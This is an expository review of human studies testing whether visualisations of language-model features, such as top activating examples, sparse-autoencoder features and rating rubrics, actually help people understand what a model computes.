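# Do Visualisations of Language Model Features Help People Understand the Model? Evidence from Human Studies

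## What people are shown and what a study can measure

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to describe what a trained model computes in terms a person can follow. This is hard for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Engineers write the training procedure, but that procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model computes, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading those numbers directly. Researchers therefore make pictures of them: snippets of text with some words shaded, charts of how often an internal unit responds, and lists of words that the unit makes more likely. Papers use these pictures to support claims about models, and public websites offer thousands of them. A modest number of experiments with human participants have examined whether the pictures improve people's understanding of the model. Those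 experiments are hard to compare because "understanding the model" means something different from one to the next.

### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Almost all current models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has a vector (a list of numbers), which each layer of the model revises before passing it on (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024). Each layer contains neurons, and each neuron takes the token's vector and outputs a single number, its activation. The larger the number, the more strongly the neuron responds to that token in that context.

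Many neurons in language models are hard to interpret because they respond to more than one recognisable thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website), English dialogue and academic citations. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a picture of it shows several unrelated things at once. One explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more things than it has neurons, by using a different combination of neurons for each.

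A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the vector of activations at one token, x, and rewrites it as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, a fixed pattern across the neurons. Each f is a number, zero or above, that gives the amount of that direction in the sum, and b is a constant. Training pushes the sum close to x while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. Bricken and colleagues kept most f's at zero by penalising their total size, and in their main run they split the activity of 512 neurons into 4,096 directions. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead limited the number of active directions to eight per token. Their SAE has 6,144 directions for a vector of 768 numbers.

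Each direction, with its activation f, is an SAE feature. More broadly, a feature is any unit inside the model, whether a neuron or a learned direction, that people interpret as representing some property of the input. Rai and colleagues use the word only for the property itself. The difference matters for experiments on people because the unit exists whether or not people interpret it correctly.

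This example uses an invented feature that fires on sports statistics. At the token "rebounds" in "finished with 31 points and 12 rebounds", the SAE's sum might contain 6.0 times the sports-statistics direction, 1.2 times a direction for plural nouns and small amounts of a few more, with thousands of others at zero. The sports-statistics feature might also respond faintly to other published counts, such as votes in an election or a company's quarterly earnings. Kerrigan and colleagues found a real feature for sports statistics in a model that sorts news articles by topic, but the faint responses and the numbers here are made up.

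Besides neurons, a transformer has attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. When a head processes a token, it divides a total of 1 among the tokens it can draw on, and each token's share is its attention weight. The weight describes a pair of tokens and does not by itself represent any property of the text.

### The views

The most common view is probably a list of top activating examples. A researcher runs the model over a large collection of texts, records the feature's activation at every token, and shows the texts that score highest, with the active tokens shaded. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a website for inspecting neurons, shows 16 texts per list and cuts each one off two tokens after the token of interest. If basketball produces the invented feature's strongest responses, the list might consist entirely of lines from basketball reports, such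 as "finished with 31 points and 12 rebounds" and "averaged 8.4 assists".

Top examples show only a feature's strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning when people see only these examples. They therefore divided the range between zero and the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, drew theirs from deciles, which hold equal numbers of examples rather than cover equal ranges of activation. Both methods show viewers weaker activations too. One feature that Kerrigan and colleagues display activates most strongly on references to the Space Shuttle, but it also activates more weakly on "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space. Including weaker activations would likewise show viewers the invented feature's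 examples about election counts and earnings.

Weak activations are sometimes meaningful, though. For one neuron in the model OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in the largest positive activations, but a set of much smaller ones, which their site lists separately, occurred where "again" was a likely next word.

An activation histogram plots how many tokens fall at each level of activation, without showing the texts. For the invented feature, it would show many weak responses and a few strong ones. This shows how often the feature fires but not what it fires on, so some researchers colour the bars to show what kinds of token they contain. Bricken and colleagues did this for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 25 per cent of the tokens that barely activated the feature and 98 per cent of those with an activation above 5.

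A list of promoted tokens shows what the feature does to the model's output. The method comes from the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from the middle of the model by the matrix that normally turns the final vector into scores for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a feature's direction by the same matrix shows which tokens the feature makes more or less likely. The invented feature might promote "points", "rebounds", "assists" and "yards". This calculation leaves out the effects of later layers. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) describes an alternative that includes them by turning the feature up while the model runs and recording which tokens' scores change most.

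A written label summarises any of these in a phrase, such as "statistics in sports reports". People can write labels, but SAEs have thousands of features, so another language model now usually writes them from the top examples, the promoted tokens or both. A viewer who sees only the label depends on what its writer saw. For example, a model given only the basketball lines could easily write "basketball".

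Optimised text is generated to activate a feature rather than taken from a collection. The method in *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) starts from random tokens and swaps them one at a time, using the model's gradients to estimate how each swap would change the activation. It tries to maximise the feature's activation minus a penalty for text to which the model assigns low probability. A stronger penalty turns gibberish into readable text but lowers the activation. No single setting suits every feature, so the method keeps candidates from several settings and lets the viewer choose. For a neuron that responds to phrases like "for example", it found the misspelling "exmaple" and the phrase "ie for example", which a search through ordinary text would rarely find. Results vary with the starting tokens, and over 60 runs on that neuron the highest activation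 ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. For the invented feature, the method might produce something like "31 pts rebs assists tallied". *ContextBench* (2025) has since introduced a benchmark task of writing fluent text that strongly activates SAE features, using 205 of them. The equivalent for image models, a synthetic picture that activates a unit, is older and much better known.

Attention heatmaps look like top examples but mean something different. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) gave each word one importance score by averaging the attention weights across all the heads in the last layer of a model that classifies medical articles. They displayed the score as a background colour, as the darkness of the lettering or as a bar under the word. On a match report, such a heatmap might well shade "31" and "points", as the invented feature's examples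 do. The shading would show that the model drew on those words in processing the text, but not that a sports-statistics feature exists.

Tools in practical use usually put several views on one page. For example, SAEfarer, a dashboard by Kerrigan and colleagues, has snippets, a histogram and a box where viewers can try their own text. A study of such a page tests all the parts together, so it is hard to tell which one helped.

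### Six things "it helps" can mean

A researcher who reports that a view helps people understand a feature, or a model, may have tested any of these claims:

| Claim | What the participant does, for the sports-statistics feature |
|---|---|
| The viewer finds a pattern | Looks at the snippets and names a theme, or rates how well they hang together |
| The pattern is right | Names a theme, which the researcher then checks against the feature's behaviour on other text |
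| The viewer recognises new cases | Picks out, from a few unseen texts, the one that does (or does not) activate the feature |
| The viewer predicts activations | Estimates how strongly the feature responds to unseen text |
| The viewer predicts the model's outputs | Says what the model will produce for an unseen input |
| The viewer does a job better | Finds out, say, why a news sorter files earnings reports under Sport |

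Finding a pattern in a feature's top examples does not guarantee that a person can predict when the feature will fire. Suppose the top examples all come from basketball reports, and a viewer reasonably concludes that the feature responds to basketball. But the feature also fires on a cricket scorecard and does not fire on a story about a basketball club's new arena. Her rule therefore lacks what Bricken and colleagues call specificity (when the feature is on, the supposed context is present) and sensitivity (when the context is present, the feature is on). *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight SAE features that scored above 0.9 on automated interpretability, where a language model replaces the human reader, but had a sensitivity of zero on newly generated passages meant to activate them. The way those passages began may explain the result for three of the eight.

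The same viewer can still recognise new cases with her wrong rule. She would correctly pick a basketball box score over a recipe, but she would choose wrongly between the cricket scorecard and the arena story. A score on a recognition test therefore depends heavily on what the researcher sets beside the true example. *SAEExplainer* (2026) deliberately made the choice harder by having annotators read a label and say which of two texts with similar meanings activates the feature. People may also be able to recognise cases without being able to state a rule. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell by intuition which texts activate it, and they test this without any verbal description, using intruder detection (finding the odd one out among examples).

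Now suppose the viewer has the right rule, "sports statistics". She sorts texts without a mistake. But when asked for a number at each token, she gives "31" and "points" the same score, although the feature's real values are 1.5 and 6.0, and she gives the election count zero. She knows when the feature fires but not how strongly. The literature does not clearly separate these two claims, and the name of a test is a poor guide to which one it supports. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes people predicting activations in an image model, but its participants chose which of two images activates a unit strongly, which is much easier than giving a value for every token.

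Predicting the model's output from a feature's activation is harder, because the output depends on thousands of features together. For example, when the model is given the words "The quarterback finished with 310", a viewer who knows that the feature is active and that it promotes "points" most strongly predicts "points". The model instead writes "yards", because of other features that track American football. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two versions of the output test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output for an edited version of that input. A model is simulatable to the extent that people can make these predictions correctly.

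Even a viewer who uses a visualisation to predict outputs well may do no better at a real job. If the job is to discover why the news sorter misfiles earnings reports, a colleague who reads fifty misfiled articles may find the cause just as quickly. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) recommends testing real people on simplified tasks when the target users are hard to recruit, provided that the task keeps the essence of the application. Using a recognition score as evidence that a view is useful depends heavily on meeting that condition. Some researchers run several tests instead of relying on one. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) recruited 42 crowdworkers for intruder detection and ratings, and another 24 for forward simulation.

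### Chance, baselines and blinding

A score of, say, 74 per cent for participants shown a view means little without the score expected from guessing. That score is 50 per cent with two options and 20 per cent in Paulo and Belrose's five-example test. In the *SAEExplainer* test, annotators averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50, compared with 25 expected from guessing.

Chance is the floor for someone who knows nothing, and people rarely know nothing. They bring common sense, and they can often work out what a competent model ought to answer. The fair comparison is therefore with people who do the same task without the view:

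measured helpfulness = accuracy with the view − accuracy without it

If participants score 74 per cent with a visualisation and 62 per cent without it, its measured helpfulness is 12 percentage points. Comparing the 74 per cent with a chance score of 50 per cent would give 24 points instead. How much the choice of baseline matters depends on the task. In the image experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people who saw no reference images scored close to chance, so the two baselines give similar results. In the study by Hase and Bansal, participants who had seen some of the model's predictions but no explanations correctly predicted its verdict for about 63 per cent of film reviews and 71 per cent of income records, where chance was 50 per cent because each task had two possible answers.

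Hase and Bansal also tested people on different items from the ones explained, since an explanation can give the answer away. They balanced the items between cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, so that nobody could do well just by knowing the correct answers. Participants predicted the model's outputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and predicted once more. With a before-and-after design like this one, researchers can mistake the effect of practice for an effect of the explanations. Separate groups avoid this problem but need more people. Small effects are hard to detect with either design. Hase and Bansal had roughly 180 to 320 responses per method and type of data, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals extended about 9 to 13 points on either side of the estimate, so they could easily have missed a true gain of five points.

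The same subtraction is now also done without people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to imitate another with the help of explanations, and trains a second imitator without them. It uses the difference in their accuracy to approximate how useful the explanations are to humans, though this difference directly measures only how useful they are to the imitator.

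Perceived helpfulness is different from measured performance and much easier to collect. After each article, Carvallo and colleagues asked participants to rate how helpful the highlighted words had been on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings record opinions of the highlighting and involve no comparison with how participants would have done on plain text.

Blinding means hiding from participants any information that might bias their answers, especially which method produced the item they are judging. It matters most when the participants are the authors. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one author rated neurons and SAE features without knowing which was which. Paulo and Belrose took the intruder tests themselves, with the features shuffled and the activation level hidden. Blinding keeps raters from favouring the result they hope for. It doesn't remove what authors have learned from months of looking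 at such features, including which kinds of pattern are common, so their scores are probably closer to the best a person can do than to a newcomer's.

Participants' knowledge differs between studies. Carvallo and colleagues recruited five medical experts, who know the articles but need not know anything about transformers. Kerrigan and colleagues recruited five doctoral students in interpretability, who know about transformers but need not know the subject matter of the texts. Hase and Bansal used undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the study's explanations involve probabilities. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between people familiar with image networks and laypeople, which suggests that matching pictures takes little technical training. However, that comparison involved 23 people making an easy choice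 between images from opposite ends of the activation range. Experts might well do better than other people on a feature that fires on legal citations or fragments of code.

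## Rating how interpretable a feature looks

The simplest way to test a feature view on people is to ask their opinion. A rater looks at a page about one neuron or SAE feature, tries to say in a phrase what it responds to, and records whether they could. This measures perceived interpretability, the rater's judgement that the feature has a meaning one can state. Perceived helpfulness, by contrast, is a judgement about the view. A rating takes a minute or two and needs no answer key, so researchers have used ratings since 2022 to compare ordinary neurons with redesigned ones, neurons with SAE features, and one kind of SAE with another. The main weakness is that, without an answer key, a rater who writes "basketball" for the sports-statistics feature gets the same credit as one who writes "sports statistics".

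### One theme for most of the strong activations

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used ratings to test a change to the transformer itself. They wanted more neurons with a single meaning, and tried to get them by making the neurons in a layer compete. In an ordinary layer, each neuron's output depends only on its own input. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each input by a share that depends on all the others:

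SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax divides a total of 1 among the neurons, giving the largest share to the neuron with the largest input. If four neurons have inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the outputs are almost unchanged. If all four have an input of 1, each output falls to a quarter. SoLU therefore shrinks a property spread over many neurons much more than one represented by a single neuron. On its own, SoLU made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step after SoLU, which rescales the layer's output.

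Some of the authors rated the neurons. For each neuron, a rater had one or two minutes to look at about 20 snippets, each a few paragraphs long, in which the neuron fired strongly. Shades of red marked how strongly it fired. The rater marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase about music. Neurons from SoLU and ordinary models appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which type of model each came from. They rated 60 neurons from each type at each of five model sizes, plus 60 from a control model, for a total of 660.

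In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of ordinary neurons and 60 per cent of SoLU neurons were rated interpretable. With 60 neurons per model, the 95 per cent margin of error on a difference between two models is roughly 17 points either way. A 25-point gap at one size is therefore probably real, and chance is a poor explanation for similar gaps at four sizes. In the largest models, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33 per cent for ordinary neurons and 42 per cent for SoLU neurons, a gap well within the margin. The 16-layer control model, which had the extra normalisation but no SoLU, scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so some of the gain probably came from the normalisation.

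Elhage and colleagues could not explain the weak result at 64 layers. SoLU may do less in very deep models. They also suggest that larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater cannot work out in two minutes. If so, the neurons may be just as interpretable as those in smaller models, and may have scored lower because the test measures how quickly a person can find a meaning.

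The raters also applied different standards. One marked only about 20 per cent of ordinary neurons as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40 per cent. All three marked about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons as interpretable. When they compared notes after the unblinding, they found that the strict rater had been less willing to ignore weak activations. The finding that SoLU neurons are more interpretable is fairly safe, because all three raters agreed on it. The share of interpretable neurons in an ordinary transformer is much less certain, because it halves or doubles depending on the rater.

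Weak activations turned out to be the main problem with the method. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at its strongest activations would usually have one meaning in general. They later added a note to the paper saying that further experiments had made them doubt this, particularly for models designed to have clean strong activations. They now consider the metric "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" that aim at neurons with a single meaning.

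SoLU is a good example of such a design. It shrinks activity that is spread over many neurons, but the normalisation can then scale the small values up again, so the model can still use them. Elhage and colleagues think this explains at least part of the recovered performance. The raters saw activations from before this rescaling, and only where the neuron fired strongly. They were therefore likely to see the activations SoLU had made clearer and to miss the remaining mixture of meanings. Their ratings are good evidence that SoLU neurons have clearer themes when they fire strongly, but weak evidence that the neurons have fewer meanings.

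### A rubric with a maximum of 14

For this reason, an overlapping team changed the procedure in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Bricken and colleagues scored intervals of the activation range separately, including those where activation was weak. The only rater was co-author Adam Jermyn, who had written the scoring rubric with a colleague. He scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and SAE features.

The rater first forms an interpretation from the examples in all the intervals and the promoted tokens, then gives marks on five items. The table applies these items to the invented sports-statistics feature, with "statistics in sports reports" as the interpretation. In this example, the strongest interval contains only match statistics, a weak interval contains mostly election counts, and the promoted tokens are "points", "rebounds", "assists" and, with a much smaller effect, "Tuesday".

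| Item | Marks available | Strong interval | Weak interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fit of the active tokens | 0–5 | 5 | 2 |
| Fit of the promoted tokens | 0–3 | 2 | 2 |
| If some promoted tokens do not fit, a clear gap in size between their effects and the rest | 0–1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 14 | 11 |

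The available marks add up to 15, but no feature can score 15. A feature whose promoted tokens all fit gets 3 marks for them but cannot get the extra mark, which is only for features with misfits. The invented feature therefore gets the highest achievable score even though "Tuesday" is a misfit.

A more serious consequence is that a weak interval could pass as interpretable even if none of its tokens fit the interpretation. Only the item on active tokens deals with the interval being scored. The other four items, on the interpretation and the promoted tokens, concern the feature as a whole and can contribute 9 marks. Bricken and colleagues considered features "quite interpretable" above a score of 8, a threshold they call very subjective, so those four items could be enough if the rater remained confident in the interpretation after seeing the interval. A score of 12 is safer, because it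 requires at least 3 of the 5 marks for active tokens.

The median SAE feature interval scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it. The zero is compatible with the 35 per cent of ordinary neurons that passed the SoLU test, because the median is 0 whenever a rater can make sense of fewer than half the neurons. The gap between 0 and 12 is too large for any plausible disagreement about the rubric to close. Within features, the stronger intervals fitted the interpretations better than the weaker ones did. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may be slightly off from the ideal one, which would make its weak activations inconsistent.

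The absolute score is harder to trust than the gap between features and neurons. There was only one rater, so nobody knows whether a second would also have given 12. The 412 intervals come from 162 units and are not independent. Before sampling, Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 of the 4,096 features because they never fired and 292 because they fired extremely rarely. They had reasons to think the rare ones were an artefact of training, but they also report that almost none of these were interpretable, so excluding them can only have helped the score. Blinding was probably incomplete, since a page of unrelated themes strongly suggests that the unit is a neuron. One online commenter, who found the description of the scoring vague, readily accepted that features beat neurons but could not tell how useful the interpretations were in absolute terms.

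The most informative part of the study is a control experiment. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their trained transformer to remove what it had learned, then trained an SAE on the scrambled model's activations. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on odd subsets of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the team could not make much sense of them.

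Human and automated scores disagreed about these features. In the automated test, the language model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature and then used it to predict the feature's activations on new text. The scrambled model's median feature scored higher on this test than the trained model's, because the scrambled model had more features that respond to a single word, and they responded to it more exclusively. An explanation such as "fires on the word *nature*" is easy to write and apply. Among features that respond to more than one token, the trained model's scored higher. Jermyn rated the trained model's features higher overall. The scrambled model's features fell into two groups, one rated 0 and the other rated above 0 but below the trained model's features.

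Part of that human preference comes from the rubric. Shuffled weights cannot promote sensible tokens, so the positive group lost the marks for promoted tokens. It could still earn full marks for confidence, active tokens and specificity, for a total of 11. That is three above the "quite interpretable" threshold, even though the network has learned nothing about language. A rater who looks only at activating snippets can't even mark the feature down for its promoted tokens. Words recur in text regardless of how the network processes them, and an SAE can pick up that recurrence, so a clear theme may reflect the dataset rather than the model.

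### Yes, maybe or no

Later studies replaced the 14-point scale with three answers and mostly compared one sparse method with another. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tested whether their new Gated SAE, which reconstructs activations more accurately, also has more interpretable features. A Gated SAE uses separate calculations to decide which features are on and how strongly. Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. They saw the features in random order and weren't told which type of SAE each came from. For each feature, they typed an explanation if there was one and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether it was interpretable.

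The team matched each Gated feature with a standard one from the same model, layer and part of the layer, judged by the same rater, so a rater's strictness affected both scores in a pair. With "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a one-sided p-value of 0.060. Neither model gave a clear result alone, with intervals of −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia and −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma. The team concluded that Gated features are at least comparable to standard ones, but did not claim that they are better. Because of a debugging problem, raters knew when a feature came from Gemma's attention layers, but this did not reveal which SAE it came from.

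This careful design still had the weakness that worried Elhage and colleagues, because raters had to decide whether an explanation existed "in particular for its highest activating examples". In *Jumping Ahead*, a follow-up from the same group, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) showed raters examples from the full range of activations and asked whether a feature was mostly monosemantic (had mostly one meaning). They compared Gated SAEs with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations at each token, and JumpReLU SAEs, which set an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, all trained on the model Gemma 2 9B, giving 405 judgements in total.

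The three types received similar ratings. Each type had only 135 judgements, so the 95 per cent margin on a difference between two types is about 12 percentage points when roughly half the features pass. The study could therefore have missed differences that a researcher might care about. An SAE of this size has about 131,000 features, so two raters would almost never see the same one. The data therefore can't show how well raters agree, although the SoLU study had given good reason to check.

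Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, compared SAEs with transcoders. Both are wide networks with few active features, but an SAE learns to reproduce the model's activations, while a transcoder learns to imitate what one layer of the model does to its input. They rated 50 randomly chosen features of each kind from Pythia-410M. They shuffled the features, looked only at the top activating examples, and did not check which kind each feature was until they had finished.

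| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but apparently fires on a single token whatever the context | 6 | 16 |

The first row includes the features in the last row. On the main count, 82 per cent of transcoder features and 76 per cent of SAE features were interpretable. The 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points, so Dunefsky and colleagues reasonably describe the two kinds as about equally interpretable.

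The last row matters more, though. Without the single-token features, 35 transcoder features and 22 SAE features remain, a difference of 26 points with a margin of about 19. Single-token features were also common in the scrambled network. They still have some value, since a trained model has to recognise words too. But a "Yes" for "fires on *nature*" is a very different finding from a "Yes" for something like "numbers that count people", and a three-answer scale counts them the same. This is only one count on 50 features for each method, and the category rests on the authors' impressions, but it suggests that some of the ties between methods occur because the question is too easy to pass.

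### Raters from outside the team

Nearly all of these ratings came from people who build or study such features professionally, often the authors themselves, and newcomers might judge the same features differently. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) provides the best check on this. It used the same three answers for neurons and SAE features of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. The authors rated a random mixture of 640 displays per layer without knowing which were neurons. Because their expertise might bias them, they also recruited 16 non-experts. Both groups rated the SAE features well above the neurons in every layer, so the authors' taste is unlikely to explain the advantage of features over neurons, at least for images.

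In the same study, ratings depended heavily on how features were displayed. Showing the patch on which a feature fired most strongly and the class of the image made features considerably easier to interpret than showing the usual whole image. An interpretability score therefore reflects both the feature and its display, so one cannot safely compare scores from studies that used different displays. Scores were also lower in the middle layers, where some features responded to things like the narrow space between two objects and took a lot of effort to recognise. This seems to match the explanation that Elhage and colleagues proposed for their 64-layer model, and it is another reason to treat "No" as "not in the time allowed".

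Researchers can also avoid deciding where to set the bar by asking people to compare features. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) put 1,000 questions to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers compared two sets of images, each containing the images that most strongly activated one neuron, and the researchers checked the answers against a computed score of how alike the images in a set are. People agreed with the score 93.5 per cent of the time when the two neurons' scores were 0.8 to 0.9 apart, but only 55.7 per cent of the time when they were less than 0.1 apart, where guessing would give 50 per cent. People can evidently tell a very coherent set from an incoherent one, but they barely notice small differences. They would probably find it easy to compare neurons with SAE features, but harder to compare features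 from Gated and JumpReLU SAEs.

Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated 40 language model features for *From Input to Output* (2026). A system had written interpretations of what turns each feature on, what the feature does to the output, and how the two connect. The researchers independently rated how plausible the third interpretation was. They agreed far more than the SoLU raters had. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865, and they gave the same verdict on 37 of the 40 features when a rating of 4 or more counted as a pass. However, the sample deliberately included features with low, middle and high automated scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Agreement was also easier because the researchers judged the same written interpretation instead of each coming up with their own. Both could also find an interpretation plausible even if it is false.

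Some recent studies use language models instead of human raters, or keep humans only as a check. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) repeats the blinded design with two language models as judges, which rated the coherence of 25 features per SAE type from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74. The judges found a concept for all 25 features of a standard SAE, 24 of a moderately compressed one and 21 of a heavily compressed one. The paper describes the moderately compressed SAE as statistically indistinguishable from the standard one, but this is a weak finding with only 25 features from each. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o scores 100 features per method with a rubric, and human annotators check its annotations. The 100 features had already passed filters for activation strength and number of contexts. The average score therefore applies only to features that pass those filters,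 much as the median of 12 applies only to features that fire reasonably often.

### From a hypothesis to an understood feature

People often move from "raters found most features interpretable" to "we understand most features". The step needs at least five premises:

1. One rule fits the examples on the page.
2. Those examples represent the whole range of the feature's activations.
3. The feature also fires on other texts that fit the rule.
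4. The pattern comes from something the model learned, and not just from the way words recur in text.
5. A person who knows the rule can tell what will and will not activate the feature.

A rating supports the first premise directly, because the rater has looked at the feature. But the standard for calling a feature interpretable is a convention. Under the SoLU rule, up to a fifth of the strongest activations can go unexplained, and a theme that seems to cover the rest may still be wrong.

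The design of the page determines whether the examples are representative. Bricken and colleagues and the JumpReLU study showed examples from the full range of activations, but the transcoder ratings, which came two years after the SoLU study, used only the top-activating examples.

No rating procedure described here properly tests whether the feature also activates on other texts that fit the pattern. Raters saw texts that activate the feature. Elhage and colleagues point out that their raters saw a text that fits the pattern without activating the feature only when one happened to be in the same snippet. The 14-point rubric has no item for this. It gives a mark for specificity, but even a narrow interpretation can cover texts that do not activate the feature.

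Bricken and colleagues describe a feature that a rater could score highly and still misunderstand. It fires on some strings of base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits, but not on many others. Two other features in the same SAE covered letters and digits in such strings, and at first the team saw no rule for this one. They then found that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text; the clue was a token that decodes to six spaces. A rater who saw only the activating examples could write "base64", find that every example fitted, and give nearly full marks, but that description would wrongly predict that the feature fires on an encoded photograph.

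The scrambled network is relevant to the fourth premise. Of the human ratings of language-model features described here, only Jermyn's included this kind of control. Promoted tokens offer some protection, because they depend on weights that are not used to train the SAE. If a rater finds that a feature both fires on match statistics and promotes "rebounds", they have learned something about the model that the snippets alone could not show.

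The last premise concerns what a person can do with the rule, and it can fail even when the rule is right. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tested this with 24 AI experts from the authors' own institution and 12 GPT-2 features, chosen because their written descriptions were accurate. Participants read a description, then wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. Their score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss. One feature fires on variants of "expected to". Its description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation, so one participant offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly. Another description mentioned hours "in the 'p.m.' format", which a participant took to mean any time in the evening, leaving out the "p.m." required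 to activate the feature. With a compact notation that spelled out the required tokens, participants scored as well or better on 9 of the 12 features, but substantially worse on two of the others. The notation for one of these said only "days of the week", and many participants wrote a bare "Monday", which barely activated the feature because the day has to appear inside a full sentence.

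## When the pattern a viewer sees is the wrong one

A correct interpretation of a feature has to fit both the examples on the page and the texts that the page leaves out, including those that do not activate the feature. The viewer who wrote "basketball" for the sports-statistics feature had a plausible interpretation, because it fit the examples she saw. She could not have found her mistake by studying that list of basketball reports more carefully.

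Her description has low specificity, as the cricket scorecard showed, and low sensitivity, as the story about the new arena showed. Specificity and sensitivity are conditional probabilities:

specificity = P(the text fits the description, given that the feature fires)

sensitivity = P(the feature fires, given that the text fits the description)

In medicine, "specificity" means the share of healthy people who test negative. The quantity defined here is what machine-learning researchers usually call precision.

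Suppose a researcher runs the model on 10,000 snippets and counts them like this:

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About basketball | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not about basketball | 80 | 9,620 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The specificity of "basketball" is 120/200, or 0.60, and its sensitivity is 120/300, or 0.40. If the 20 strongest activations all come from basketball reports, a page of top examples will still fit the description perfectly. Neither number is enough to judge a description on its own. The description "any text" has a specificity of 1, because everything that activates the feature is text, but its sensitivity is only 0.02. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because the "basketball" rule predicts correctly for 97.4 per cent of the snippets, while always predicting that the feature won't activate is correct for 98 per cent.

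### From a shared theme to a represented one

People who read a feature's top activating examples tend to conclude that the feature represents the theme they see in the examples. That conclusion depends on further assumptions, any of which can be false.

| Premise | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The theme is really in the examples | Three of ten unrelated snippets happen to mention money, and the viewer sees "finance" |
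| The viewer has picked the shared property that activates the feature | Every line is about basketball, but the feature responds to the statistics |
| Another collection of texts would show the same theme | In a collection of company reports, the top examples are all quarterly earnings |
| Weaker activations have the same theme | The feature responds faintly to election counts |
| Texts with the theme reliably activate the feature | The feature fires on most box scores but misses some for no visible reason |
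| The feature reflects something the model learned | An untrained network also has a feature that fires on "rebounds" |

When examples share several properties, looking at them more closely does little to show which one the feature responds to. Twenty basketball box scores, for instance, are all about sport, all about basketball and all full of numerals. Each description fits all 20 equally well, and only different texts could show which one is right.

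### One neuron, several themes

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much the choice of texts matters. BERT is an early transformer that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

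Neuron 221 had a different clear theme in each collection the paper describes. Its top Quora questions asked what a particular song meant. Its top sentences from the question-answering passages began with a date and reported an event. Its top sentences from the novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher with only the Quora data would have had good reason to label the neuron "questions about song meanings", but would have been wrong about what it does in the other collections.

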